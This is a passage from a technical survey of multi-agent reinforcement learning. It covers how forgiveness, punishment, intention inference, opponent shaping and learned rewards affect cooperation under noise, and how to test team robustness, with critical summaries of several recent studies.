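Often an agent has no motor reading and must respond to what its partner did without knowing why. When rewards differ, retaliation for an accident also looks like a defection, so it can provoke more retaliation. An agent that never retaliates avoids this problem but invites exploitation.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how large both dangers are. As before, each agent earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and its partner earns 0.

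### How one accident becomes a feud

Suppose two tit-for-tat agents occasionally play the opposite of the move they intended. They cooperate until agent A defects by accident. In the next round, agent B copies that defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. From then on they take turns defecting, and each averages a payoff of 2.5 per round. A second accident may restore mutual cooperation, but it may also leave both agents defecting, with a payoff of 1 each per round, until a third accident.

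In the long run, the four combinations of moves are equally common. Without a misfire, each combination leads to exactly one other or to itself, no two lead to the same one, and misfires are equally likely in both directions. The average reward is therefore

$$\frac{3 + 0 + 5 + 1}{4} = 2.25.$$

This holds for any error rate above zero, because rarer errors only slow the decline. Sigmund (2010), in *The Calculus of Selfishness*, derives how the chance of cooperating changes from round to round. For two tit-for-tat agents with a misfire rate of $\varepsilon$, the gap between this chance and one half shrinks by a factor of $1 - 2\varepsilon$ each round. At a misfire rate of 1%, the gap halves about every 34 rounds, and by round 100 each agent cooperates only 57% of the time. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out that two such agents earn the same long-run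 average payoff as two agents that choose at random.

The result is worse if errors go only one way. Sigmund considers players who sometimes fail to help, perhaps because they have run out of money, but never help by mistake. Two such tit-for-tat players end up defecting forever, which earns 1 per round in this game.

### The largest safe forgiveness rate

Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability $q$ after its partner defects. This forgiveness shortens the retaliation that follows an accidental defection to an average of $(1-q)/q$ rounds, which is nine rounds at $q = 0.1$ and two at $q = 1/3$.

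The forgiveness rate must stay low enough that a selfish partner has no reason to defect on purpose. If errors are very rare, a partner that defects once and then returns to cooperating gains $5 - 3 = 2$ immediately. In the next round it earns 3 if the agent forgives it and 0 otherwise, so on average it loses $3(1-q)$. The defection does not pay if

$$2 \le 3(1-q), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad q \le \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

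The partner could also defect in every round, which would earn it $5q + (1-q) = 1 + 4q$ on average. This exceeds 3 only when $q$ is above 1/2, so the first limit is the one that matters. With $T$ for the temptation to defect (5), $R$ for the reward for mutual cooperation (3), $P$ for mutual defection (1) and $S$ for cooperating alone (0), the general formula is

$$q_{\max} = \min\Big\{1 - \frac{T-R}{R-S},\; \frac{R-P}{T-P}\Big\}.$$

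Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published this formula in 1992, and *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (Brembs, 1996) gives its value as 1/3 for these payoffs.

Above the limit, the agent can be exploited. The second column of the table shows what two agents with the same forgiveness rate earn at a misfire rate of 1%. The other columns show what happens with a selfish partner when errors are too rare to matter.

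| Forgiveness rate | Two such agents | Selfish partner's best policy | Partner earns | Forgiving agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | Cooperate | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.91 | Cooperate | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 2.97 | Cooperate | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.98 | Defect every other round | 3.25 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 2.99 | Always defect | 4.20 | 0.20 |

Self-play scores keep rising as agents become more forgiving, so a designer who tuned the forgiveness rate in self-play would set it far too high. Most of the benefit comes from the first small amount of forgiveness, so agents lose little by staying well below the limit.

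There are good reasons to do so. With a discount factor of 0.9, the partner gives less weight to future retaliation, and the limit falls to 0.26. Frequent errors lower it too, because some retaliation then fails to happen. At a misfire rate of $\varepsilon$ without discounting, the partner's net gain from one more defection is

$$(2 - \varepsilon) - (3 + \varepsilon)(1 - 2\varepsilon)(1 - q).$$

The forgiveness limit is 0.29 when 5% of moves misfire and 0.23 when 10% do. When more than about 22% of moves misfire, an agent does better by defecting, even against one that never forgives on purpose.

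An agent that begins among defectors may need to be stricter at first. Brembs describes a simulation by Nowak and Sigmund in which 100 strategies competed and the successful ones became more common. Strategies close to constant defection spread first, then strict tit-for-tat replaced them, and then generous tit-for-tat replaced the strict version. Sigmund stresses that generous tit-for-tat could not have displaced the defectors without the strict version. A training population should therefore include strict reciprocators even if the designer wants a forgiving agent in the end.

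Another simple rule, win-stay, lose-shift, repeats a move that earned 5 or 3 and changes one that earned 1 or 0. Two agents that follow it recover quickly from a misfire, since both defect once and then return to cooperating. But a constant defector earns 5 and 1 alternately against this rule, an average of 3, which is the same as mutual cooperation earns. Even rare errors give the defector an advantage. At a misfire rate of 1%, it averages 2.99 against an agent that follows the rule, while two agents that both follow the rule average 2.95.

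Agents that remember more rounds have more ways to cooperate. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* finds that almost all the cooperative strategies it identifies remain approximate equilibria when errors are vanishingly rare. But if agents make errors in a few percent of rounds, a designer still has to test the chosen strategy at that error rate.

### Forgiveness with a shared reward

A shared reward removes the upper limit on forgiveness. When both agents receive the sum of the two payoffs, cooperating is always the best response, so an agent should cooperate whatever its partner did in the last round. Retaliating against an accidental defection reduces the next reward from 6 to 5, and defecting against a partner that always defects reduces the reward from 5 to 2.

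A partner cannot exploit this generosity, because defecting deliberately would lower its own reward. At a misfire rate of 1%, two agents that always cooperate earn 5.98 each, compared with 4.50 each for two tit-for-tat agents. Copying a reciprocal strategy from a mixed-motive task into a shared-reward team therefore causes cycles of retaliation and brings no benefit.

### Inferring whether a defection was an accident

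An agent with a fixed forgiveness rate treats every defection alike. It could instead estimate whether its partner meant to defect. Suppose 5% of moves come out as the opposite of what the player intended. If the agent was 98% sure that its partner would intend to cooperate, there is a 72% chance that a defection was an accident. If it was only 90% sure, the chance is 32%. An accident is more likely than not only if the agent was more than 95% sure.

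*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* builds agents that reason in this way. They treat the partner's intention as a hidden state and its executed move as a noisy observation, and learn from experience how the partner reacts. The comparison agents learn in a similar way but assume the partner intended every executed move. In the tuning runs, pairs of each type earned the following average rewards per round.

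| Misfire rate | Agents that infer intentions | Agents that use executed moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| 5% | 2.80 | 2.66 |
| 10% | 2.76 | 2.61 |
| 15% | 2.36 | 2.51 |
| 20% | 1.89 | 2.28 |

In the larger main experiment, with 30 runs of 5,000 rounds, the advantage had already disappeared at 10%. At 15%, the agents that infer intentions both cooperated in only a quarter of rounds.

The agents failed because each correctly judged that its partner was likely to turn hostile, and retaliated, which made its partner's similar judgment correct too. Mistaking accidents for hostility was not the cause. The agents planned five rounds ahead, and at a misfire rate of 15%, a cooperative partner would produce an easily forgivable pattern in 97% of five-round periods, while a hostile one would do so in under 3%. But each agent's estimate of the chance that cooperation would survive the next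 round had fallen to 76%, which gives a 26% chance that it would survive all five. At a misfire rate of 5%, the chances were 95% for the next round and 79% for all five.

This collapse did not happen with a tit-for-tat partner, whose rule never changes. The paper reports a consistent advantage for inference with this partner, but the advantage seems small, since both types averaged 2.57 at a 10% misfire rate in the tuning runs. Also, only the inferring agents had the true misfire rate. In a stag hunt, where an agent has no reason to exploit a cooperating partner, the two types performed similarly. Repeated accidents can still push an agent's trust below the level it needs to keep hunting.

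How often the agents revise their model of the partner matters more than the choice between the two methods. At a misfire rate of 5%, inferring agents averaged 2.80 when they updated the model every 50 rounds and 1.83 when they updated it every five. With frequent updates, a short run of accidents can change the agents' behavior before later evidence corrects the impression.

### Exploration as a source of accidents

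Learning agents also make accidental moves because they explore by trying random actions. If an agent chooses between cooperating and defecting by coin toss on 2% of its moves, it takes the unintended action 1% of the time, which is enough to ruin cooperation between tit-for-tat agents. A designer can reduce exploration before deployment, but the agents may already have learned from the breakdown in cooperation.

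Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with 900 agents on a grid. Each agent played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbors and saw only its own last move and theirs. All the agents used one neural network to estimate the values of cooperating and defecting. The agents explored heavily at first and less as training went on. The researchers then stopped the learning and measured cooperation at the same low level of randomness in every condition.

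More exploration during training led to less cooperation afterward, and the effect was stronger when the payoffs favored defection more. The effect also appeared when the payoffs stayed fixed. Training was stable, but the difference between the estimated values of cooperating and defecting shrank toward zero. If the difference is 0.01, then with the level of randomness used in the test, an agent chooses the action it values more only 52% of the time.

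Weng and Lee attribute the collapse to the network's internal representation rather than to the conflict of interest alone. The same local pattern can mean different things at different stages of training. Four cooperating neighbors may indicate stable cooperation early on, but later they may be a brief accident among agents that mostly defect. A network that receives data from every agent and every stage, with no indication of the stage, has to give both situations the same values.

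Their best evidence is an experiment that changed only the network's inputs. When agents also observed the current level of exploration and how far training had progressed, cooperation rose slightly as exploration increased, instead of falling. Adding only one of these signals helped over part of the exploration range and then failed.

Splitting the agents into ten groups with separate networks gives weaker evidence, because cooperation became less sensitive to heavy exploration but was also much lower overall. The researchers therefore defined collapse as a cooperation rate below 15% for the groups, compared with 55% for the single network. Cooperation also depended on how the agents were connected. It declined in much the same way on a grid, on a network of communities and on a random network with four neighbors per agent, but it was low at every level of exploration on a small-world network,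 which adds long-distance links.

These results show that the conflict of interest alone does not explain the collapse, though it may still contribute. Exploration also makes reciprocity less reliable, because a neighbor's response is a weaker predictor of its next one. Running the same network with a shared reward would help separate the two causes, but Weng and Lee did not include that test.

### Shaping how a partner learns

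A tit-for-tat agent influences its partner by responding to past moves. In opponent shaping, an agent instead predicts how its own policy will change what the partner learns. Let $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ be the parameters of the two policies. An ordinary learner improves $J_i(\theta_i, \theta_j)$ as if $\theta_j$ were fixed. A shaper improves

$$J_i\big(\theta_i,\; \theta_j + \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_j} J_j(\theta_i, \theta_j)\big),$$

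its own return after the partner has taken a learning step of size $\eta$. This uses the same look-ahead as the manipulators described earlier, but the shaper wants a higher reward for itself rather than a harder test for someone else. LOLA, which Jakob Foerster and coauthors introduced in 2018, is the best-known example.

If no moves misfire, a partner's net gain from defecting once is $2 - 3(1-q) = 3q - 1$, where $q$ is the forgiveness rate the shaper chooses. Keeping $q$ below 1/3 makes this gain negative, so the partner learns to cooperate. Noise weakens this incentive. Against strict tit-for-tat, an extra defection lowers the partner's total reward by 1 without misfires, but by only 0.58 when 10% of moves misfire and 0.12 when 20% do. A partner learning from a limited number of rounds could easily miss such a small difference.

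Shaping also does not always produce cooperation. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trained language models to shape opponents that began with different policies. The more cooperative the opponent was at first, the faster the shaper stopped cooperating and the less it cooperated in the end. Opponents that began by defecting needed a longer period of cooperation before the shaper could exploit them. These experiments show that shaping can withstand a change of opponent, but they did not test misfires. For a designer who wants both agents to do well, a shaper that gets better at exploiting its partner is a failure, even if its own score is robust.

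### Adaptive punishment

Tit-for-tat punishes by withdrawing cooperation, which can start a cycle of retaliation. If agents can fine one another instead, the punisher can keep cooperating. But fining usually lowers the punisher's own payoff, so each agent would rather leave it to the others, which creates a second free-rider problem.

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, address this with a built-in rule called APC. Each agent first trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would hurt it most. It treats an action as a defection if the network gives it more probability than a uniform choice would, and imposes a larger fine for a more harmful one. The agent also divides time into windows and checks whether defections are becoming less frequent. Roughly, it punishes with probability

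$$p = 1 - \frac{\text{past windows in which punishment failed}}{\text{past windows}}.$$

The paper illustrates the incentive with a public goods game. Each of five agents can put 1 unit into a pot, which the game triples and divides equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own unit, losing 0.4. If each of the other four agents fines a non-contributor $\delta$, contributing is the better choice when $4\delta > 0.4$, or $\delta > 0.1$. In simulations, a fine of 0.2 produced full cooperation only when the cost of punishing was low, and full cooperation across the whole range of punishment costs required a fine of at least 0.3.

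APC earned the highest total reward in four larger games, with five training runs each. In the Coin Game, an agent earns 1 for any coin it collects, but its partner loses 2 if the coin is the partner's color. APC agents learned to leave each other's coins alone and earned a total of 24.6. LOLA agents, which could also punish, learned this only in part. The total fell to 0.01 when the researchers replaced the trained prediction network with an untrained one, so the method depends on identifying the right actions. When all agents used the method, always punishing detected defections worked as well as adaptive punishment, because the agents soon stopped defecting. The adaptive rule was useful mainly against partners that did not respond to fines.

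Tang and colleagues tested APC with partners that acted at random or always defected, and it gradually stopped fining them. They did not test misfired or misread moves, but the rule suggests that fines would not improve an honest agent that misfires at a steady rate. If its misfire rate is above the method's tolerance, most windows would count as failures and the fines would fade. If the rate is below the tolerance, the other agents would keep fining its accidents. Neither case would start a cycle of retaliation like tit-for-tat's, because a fine is not a defection in the underlying game.

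Fines deter defection less when agents misread each other's moves. If each observer mistakes contributing for defecting, or the reverse, with probability $m$, a fine must exceed $0.1/(1-2m)$ to make contributing worthwhile. With the paper's fine of 0.7, punishment would still deter defection at misreading rates up to about 43%, if agents always punish what they see as defection.

The adaptive rule itself may be the greater weakness. With accurate observations and a fine of 0.7, agents must punish at least one defection in seven to make contributing worthwhile. A patient selfish agent could keep defecting until the others punished it less often than that, and then continue with few fines. An agent that refuses to respond to fines looks the same as one that cannot. The designer must also know the gain from defecting in advance to choose a fine large enough to cancel it.

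### Learning a reward for resilience

Forgiveness and punishment change how agents respond to one another, but a designer who controls the rewards can change the incentives directly. The simplest way is to give every agent the group's total reward. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano instead learned a reward from examples of groups that coped well or badly with a disruption (*Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, 2026).

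In their main task, two agents move around an 8 × 8 grid and eat apples from one tree, which starts with 16. Apples grow back faster when more of them remain. Each agent is tempted to eat quickly, but if either one eats the last apple, none grow back.

The researchers measured resilience by comparing runs with and without a disruption. They tracked how much each agent had eaten, how many apples remained, how unequally the agents had eaten, and how long they went between apples. For each measure $k$, let $F_k$ be the average ratio of the disrupted to the undisrupted value while conditions worsen, and $G_k$ the same ratio during recovery. If the disruption begins at time $t_d$ and these phases last $\Delta t_f$ and $\Delta t_r$, the score is

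$$\rho_k = \frac{t_d + F_k\, \Delta t_f + G_k\, \Delta t_r}{t_d + \Delta t_f + \Delta t_r}.$$

The published definition integrates the ratios, but an undisturbed run scores 1 only if they are averaged. Suppose a disruption comes at step 500 of a 1,000-step run, and the ratio averages 0.5 for the next 100 steps and 0.8 for the last 400. The score is (500 + 50 + 320)/1,000 = 0.87. The steps before the disruption count in full, so a late disruption can leave the score high even if the system recovers poorly.

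A harmonic mean combines the measures, so one bad result lowers the overall score sharply. A group therefore cannot score well by preserving the apples if one agent gets very few of them. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary mean of 0.75 but a harmonic mean of 0.6.

To learn a reward, the researchers recorded 500 runs by agents that moved at random. Halfway through each run, they removed some of the apples but left at least one. They ranked the runs by resilience and looked for a reward function $\hat R$ that gave higher totals to the more resilient runs. The version they eventually chose penalizes each pair of runs, with run $i$ the more resilient, by

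$$\max\Big\{0,\; \delta_{ij} - \Big(\sum_{s \in \tau_i} \hat R(s) - \sum_{s \in \tau_j} \hat R(s)\Big)\Big\}.$$

The penalty disappears once run $i$'s total reward exceeds run $j$'s by the margin $\delta_{ij}$. Both agents receive the same reward $\hat R$, which depends only on the current state, rather than the resilience score itself. In the hybrid version, each agent also receives a reward for the apples it eats. This additional reward matters because some of the learned rewards preserved the apples by making agents eat very little.

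The final test lasted 5,000 steps and had three disruptions. Apples disappeared at step 1,250, growth slowed temporarily from step 2,500, and one agent moved at random from step 3,750 to 3,900. Only the disappearance of apples had occurred while the researchers were learning the reward. They compared PPO agents trained on the hybrid reward with agents that moved at random, ordinary PPO agents that received 1 per apple, and QMIX agents. They raised QMIX's reward to 10 per apple because with a reward of 1 its agents settled in areas without apples.

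Agents with the hybrid reward ate the last apple in only 13.2% of 500 episodes, a much lower rate than any baseline's. They also ate more apples in total, and their episodes lasted longer. One agent roamed widely while the other stayed along the right edge, whereas ordinary PPO agents crowded into the same corner and competed for the same apples.

Agents trained with the hybrid reward scored significantly higher on resilience than agents that moved randomly or used ordinary PPO, but not significantly higher than QMIX agents. The clearest advantage of the hybrid reward was therefore that agents kept eating without exhausting the tree, not that they recovered better by the paper's measure.

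A larger task gave a similar result. Four agents shared three trees on a 16 × 16 grid, and a tree died permanently once the agents had picked all its apples. The researchers learned a new reward from 400 random runs, using the settings that had worked in the smaller task. They tested each method in 50 episodes of 2,000 steps, removing apples at step 300.

| Method | Resilience | Apples eaten | Steps survived | Episodes in which an agent ate the last apple |
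|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid reward | 0.889 | 22.9 | 1,923 | 6 of 50 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.814 | 16.7 | 1,450 | 25 of 50 |
| Random movement | 0.274 | 14.5 | 760 | 50 of 50 |

The drop from 25 episodes to six is far larger than chance would explain. The hybrid reward and ordinary PPO differed significantly in resilience in the smaller task, but not here.

The method also required more expert knowledge than its description suggests. The best version of $\hat R$ was a weighted sum of six handcrafted features: the number of apples left, each agent's distance to the nearest apple, the difference between those distances, and the density of apples around each agent. The researchers tried 27 configurations before choosing it. Versions that learned from the raw state did worse, possibly because 500 runs were too few. Computing the resilience score also requires knowing when the disruption began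 and having full information about the orchard.

The baselines did not include PPO agents that shared their apples equally, so it is hard to know how much of the benefit came from learning about resilience and how much from giving selfish agents any common reward. Willis and colleagues had already obtained good harvests in a similar orchard by having agents share part of their rewards, but they did not test disruptions.

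### What carries over

Most of the methods for protecting reciprocity are unnecessary in a shared-reward team. Agents can forgive every time (a forgiveness rate of 1), and fines only waste reward because every member already has a reason to avoid mistakes. A fine of 0.7 that also takes 0.7 from the punisher lowers the team's total by 1.4. Shaping a partner to value cooperation is equally pointless, but predicting how it will learn may still help the team agree on a convention.

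In a fully cooperative team, a teammate's motive is not in doubt, but an agent can still use intention inference to estimate whether a fault will last and whether another agent should take over the job. Slow updates are sensible when errors are frequent and brief, but they would delay the response to a permanent breakdown.

The problem Weng and Lee found could affect any team that shares one network, because the network mixes data from different stages of training regardless of the rewards. Designers can easily try adding the exploration level and training progress to the network's inputs. For deployment, they should fix both at their final values and check that the team still performs well.

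The learned orchard reward needs the smallest change because its resilience part is already the same for every agent. Replacing each agent's reward for its own apples with a reward for the group's total would make the setting fully cooperative and still discourage agents from preserving apples that nobody eats. QMIX, which was designed for teams with a shared reward, already matched the hybrid reward on resilience, so any further gain for such a team may be in avoiding depletion rather than in recovering from disruptions.

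## Testing robustness in each setting

In the orchard experiment, the hybrid reward clearly beat QMIX at avoiding depletion but not at resilience, so which method won depends on the measure. A designer therefore has to choose the measures before running the tests, and testing agents with different rewards takes more measures than testing a team that shares one reward.

### A test procedure

A tester can freeze the trained policies and proceed in five steps:

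1. Measure performance without any disturbance.
2. Vary one perturbation at a time, from none to severe.
3. Combine perturbations.
4. Replace partners.
5. End the disturbance and measure recovery.

Unless a team is also tested without the disturbance, we can't tell whether it did well under the disturbance because it is robust or because it was better to begin with.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026) varies a single perturbation, raising from 0 to 1 the probability that each of five data-collecting drones fails at any time step. Drones trained in a team of fixed size succeeded much less often as failures became more likely, while those trained in teams of varying size kept a high success rate. Because the simulation never let the last drone fail, the test at a failure probability of 1 measures how well one drone works alone.

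Perturbations that are harmless separately can cause serious failures when combined. If a robot's camera fails, a teammate can describe the scene by radio, and if only the radio fails, the robot can still see. If both fail, the robot can neither see the scene nor hear it described. *OmniPiano* (2026), a set of piano-playing tasks for simulated robot hands, lets testers combine altered observations, actions and rewards with changes in gravity, friction and starting position, and set the size and frequency of each perturbation separately.

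As in training, the partners should come from separate runs and vary in skill. If rewards differ, some should pursue their own reward.

Recovery needs a different test in each setting. Li and colleagues start a new episode from the damaged state, which works well for a power grid. But in a stag hunt, the only lasting damage from a temporary fault may be to a hunter's trust. A reset that clears the hunter's memory would erase that damage, so a mixed-motive test should let the same episode continue after the fault ends.

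### What to report

For a shared-reward team, the main results are the return under each perturbation, the lowest of these returns, and the cross-play score. The lowest return is only an upper bound on the robust value, because an untested perturbation could reduce the return further.

When rewards differ, the tester should add five measures.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Individual returns | Each agent's return, before any reward sharing |
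| Total welfare | The sum of the individual returns |
| Inequality | The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all returns are equal and $(m-1)/m$ if one of $m$ agents gets everything |
| Exploitability | What a new partner gains, and the frozen agent loses, when the partner trains only for its own reward |
| Collapse rate | The share of runs that end in a failure the group cannot reverse, such as eating the last apple |

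The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why average return is not enough to test robustness. Suppose 1% of moves are made in error. One pair consists of two strict tit-for-tat agents. The other pairs an agent that forgives 80% of defections with one that always defects.

| Pair | First agent | Second agent | Average | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two strict tit-for-tat agents | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
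| Forgiving agent and constant defector | 0.24 | 4.17 | 2.20 | 0.45 |

The averages differ by only 2%, but the tit-for-tat agents suffer equally from their cycles of retaliation, while the defector takes 95% of its pair's total.

The two policies also perform differently when tested for exploitability. Two forgiving agents earn 2.99 each when they play together. A new partner that learns to defect raises its own reward to 4.17 and cuts the forgiving agent's to 0.24. Against strict tit-for-tat, a selfish partner does best by always cooperating, which earns it 2.96 and the tit-for-tat agent 3.01.

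### 82,620 tests of shared-reward teams

Li and colleagues ran the largest study of robustness in shared-reward teams. They used 18 tasks: six with robot hands, six with swarms of small drones, three in traffic control and three in voltage control. They trained teams with MAPPO, a related method called HAPPO, and MADDPG, which adds noise to the agents' actions throughout training. They varied 15 hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate), changing one at a time from the defaults.

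For each frozen team, they measured robustness and resilience, as defined earlier, and "cooperation", which is the return without disturbances.

Six of the 13 perturbations changed what agents observed, and six changed their actions. In each group, the disturbance was random, a step-by-step worst case, or an attack that another agent had learned. Each affected either all agents weakly (a strength of 0.1) or one agent more strongly (0.2). The last perturbation changed physical properties of the environment, such as mass, and the researchers reported the worst of 50 sampled episodes. If returns are normally distributed, the worst of 50 is typically about 2.2 standard deviations below the mean even when the change does no harm, so this score partly reflects bad luck.

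Each team took one cooperation test, 13 robustness tests and 13 resilience tests, or 27 in all. The researchers counted 34 hyperparameter versions, 18 tasks and five training runs, which implies 34 × 18 × 5 = 3,060 trained teams. The total of 82,620 is the number of tests those teams took (3,060 × 27). The work took about 230,000 hours on graphics processors.

Under mild perturbations, the teams that did best in normal conditions also tended to be the most robust and resilient. This link weakened as perturbations became more severe. The correlation between severity and the weakness of the link was 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience. A designer who expects only slight noise can therefore choose the team with the best normal score, but one who expects severe faults has to test teams under those faults.

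Robustness to one type of perturbation was also a poor predictor of robustness to another, with results correlating much less across observation, action and environment perturbations than within each type. MADDPG was more robust to action noise, probably because it had trained with such noise, while MAPPO and HAPPO were more robust to observation noise.

Li and colleagues report a similar failure to generalize from perturbations of all agents to perturbations of one. This evidence is weaker because the single-agent perturbations were also twice as strong. The statistical tests may also overstate both results. The test comparing types appears to count every pair of perturbations twice, since its degrees of freedom imply 156 values but thirteen perturbations form only 78 pairs. If each pair were counted once, the difference between types would still be significant, but the difference between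 perturbing all agents and perturbing one probably would not.

Hyperparameters mattered more than the choice of algorithm in nine of the 18 tasks.

| Setting | Effect on the three measures |
|---|---|
| Keeping the best saved version of a team instead of the last | Improved them |
| Faster learning for the critic, which estimates future reward, than for the policy | Improved them |
| Leaky ReLU units, which still respond weakly to negative inputs, instead of ReLU | Improved them |
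| More exploration | Improved them for MAPPO and HAPPO, with mixed results for MADDPG |
| GAE, a common way to estimate how much better an action was than expected | Lowered them |
| PopArt, which rescales the critic's targets | Lowered them |
| One network shared by all agents | Usually lowered them, but helped when agents were interchangeable |

With the best settings for each task, cooperation rose by 52.6%, robustness by 34.8% and resilience by 60.3%. These figures are probably optimistic because the researchers used the same three measures to choose the settings. Also, keeping the best saved version cannot do worse than keeping the last one if the same tests decide which is best. The results for ERNIE, a robust training method that was not used to choose the settings, are stronger evidence. Its robustness rose by 65.8% and its resilience by 83.0%.

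### Random actions in simulated battles

A more recent test shows how much the interpretation of a result can depend on the undisturbed baseline. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) introduces LEICA, a method for teams whose opponents may behave in unfamiliar ways. LEICA separates what the team's actions change immediately, such as the team's own positions, from what mainly the opponents change, such as the opponents' positions. During training, it adds a reward for actions whose immediate effects are likely to influence the opponents' later behavior or the team's success.

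The experiments used SMAX, a fast simulation of StarCraft battles, and varied the opponents' tactics and starting distance. In the medium-sized version, teams trained against ten combinations of tactics and distance and then also faced five new ones. A new combination could differ from a training one in only tactics or only distance, so this is a fairly easy test of generalization.

They then replaced some of the team's actions with random ones. The table shows win rates averaged over five battles, with eight training runs each. Its first row comes from the main experiment.

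| Team actions replaced | LEICA, seen opponents | MAPPO, seen opponents | LEICA, unseen opponents | MAPPO, unseen opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.1% | 53.7% | 55.1% | 19.7% |
| 10% | 60.4% | 52.2% | 32.0% | 18.4% |
| 20% | 50.0% | 39.6% | 12.0% | 2.7% |
| 40% | 30.1% | 29.4% | 0% | 0% |

LEICA won more often than MAPPO at fault rates of 10% and 20%, and the two methods were about equal at 40%. But LEICA also had a higher win rate without faults. At a 10% fault rate, its win rate against seen opponents fell by 15.7 points, compared with 1.5 for MAPPO. LEICA is the better choice at that fault rate only because it plays better in general.

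The researchers also replaced some of the opponents' actions with random ones. MAPPO's win rate against seen opponents was 27.8% with 10% of actions replaced, 64.0% with 20% and 95.6% with 40%. LEICA's rates at the same levels were 71.3%, 83.7% and 96.4%. Random moves made the opponents easier to beat, so a high win rate at 40% is not evidence of robustness. A tester who tried only one noise level could have concluded that randomness badly hurts MAPPO or that it helps, depending on the level.

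### Unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot

The SMAX opponents are part of the environment, and the team never has to cooperate with them. Mixed-motive agents, however, may need to cooperate with strangers that have their own rewards. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents a suite for testing this, with 21 games, including Clean Up, Commons Harvest and a stag hunt, and about 85 test scenarios.

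Agents may train in a game as much as they like, but they never meet the test partners beforehand. These background partners are agents that the researchers trained separately to behave in chosen ways. One Clean Up partner, for instance, cleans only if others are cleaning. There are three kinds of test:

- In resident mode, the tested agents are the majority and must cope with a few strangers.
- In visitor mode, they are the minority and must fit in with the strangers' habits.
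- In universalization mode, copies of one agent fill every role.

Universalization exposes agents that depend on others to do a particular job. In a simulated chemistry game, one algorithm did well in ordinary training but poorly when copies of one agent had to do everything.

The main score is the average return of the tested agents alone, so an agent can score well by exploiting its partners. Leibo and colleagues recommend also reporting the partners' average return and how equally they share it.

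They compared selfish and "prosocial" versions of three learning algorithms. A selfish agent trained on its own reward, while a prosocial one trained on the group's average. On average, the prosocial agents did worse with unfamiliar partners. In the stag hunt, two of the three prosocial versions did as well as the selfish ones in training but scored much closer to random play in the tests. They had met only cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random. The partners also usually earned more with prosocial agents.

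The comparison has two weaknesses. It includes only one run of each algorithm per game. Also, no agent learned the cooking games, where full reward sharing should have been most natural, so we can't tell from those games how full sharing affects robustness.

### Recovery in a shared orchard

Melting Pot measures how well agents perform with strangers, but not how well they recover from disruptions. *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues, 2024) adds disruptions to Melting Pot's Commons Harvest game. It defines cooperative resilience as a group's ability to anticipate, prepare for, resist, recover from and transform in response to events that threaten its joint welfare.

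Their score works much like the one used for the learned orchard reward. Here the four indicators are apples left, trees left, equality of consumption, and hunger, and the score also combines results across successive disruptions. Hunger has to be inverted, because otherwise a hungrier group would score higher.

The way they combine disruptions has an odd consequence. If a group scores $J_1$ after one disruption and $J_2$ after the next, the combined score is

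$$\frac{J_1 + J_2}{2}\,\big(1 + J_2 - J_1\big).$$

This formula is meant to favor groups that learn from experience, but doing worse at first can raise a group's final score. A group that scores 0.9 both times gets 0.9, while one that scores 0.6 and then 0.9 gets 0.975. A tester should therefore also report the result for each disruption.

The researchers tested agents trained with PPO and agents that used the language model GPT-4. In nine scenarios, they removed each apple with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, one, two or three times, but left at least one apple on every tree. The PPO agents generally scored higher in these scenarios. In three more scenarios, two greedy bots joined the group for a short, medium or long time, and the GPT-4 agents scored higher in all three. After the bots left, the GPT-4 agents changed how fast they harvested, while the PPO agents continued as before.

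The ranking therefore depends on the disruption, as it did for Li and colleagues' shared-reward teams. These comparisons are rough because the researchers averaged results over only five episodes and measured time differently for the two types of agent. PPO agents moved simultaneously and met the bots for 25 to 75 steps, while GPT-4 agents took turns carrying out whole plans and met them for 5 to 15 rounds.

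### People and language models

Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents in the same orchard. A greedy bot was present throughout, and the researchers again removed apples in nine scenarios of increasing difficulty. Only some groups could communicate, with people sending voice messages of up to ten seconds and GPT-4 agents writing up to 50 words per turn.

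People's scores stayed high as disruptions became more severe, and communication helped them only a little. The GPT-4 agents were less resilient, and their scores dropped sharply without communication. When they could communicate, their scores held up in several intermediate scenarios but still fell in the harshest. The agents tended to eat everything within 250 steps.

The researchers therefore tested only people in a second experiment. It lasted 1,000 steps, and the apples grew more slowly. With communication, every score was above 0.79. On average, about a quarter of the apples and 60% of the trees remained.

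All groups played the scenarios in order of difficulty, so experience may have offset the harsher disruptions. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and the results may not apply to current models.

The choice of baseline may have increased the difference. Each group behaved differently even without disruptions, so the researchers compared them all with a common baseline, the median of the four groups' typical values. Suppose one group normally keeps 40 apples and has 32 after a disruption, while another normally keeps 10 and has 9. They score 0.80 and 0.90 against their own baselines, but 1.28 and 0.36 against a common baseline of 25, which reverses the ranking. A common baseline measures how well a group does overall, including its normal restraint, so measuring recovery alone requires each group's own baseline.

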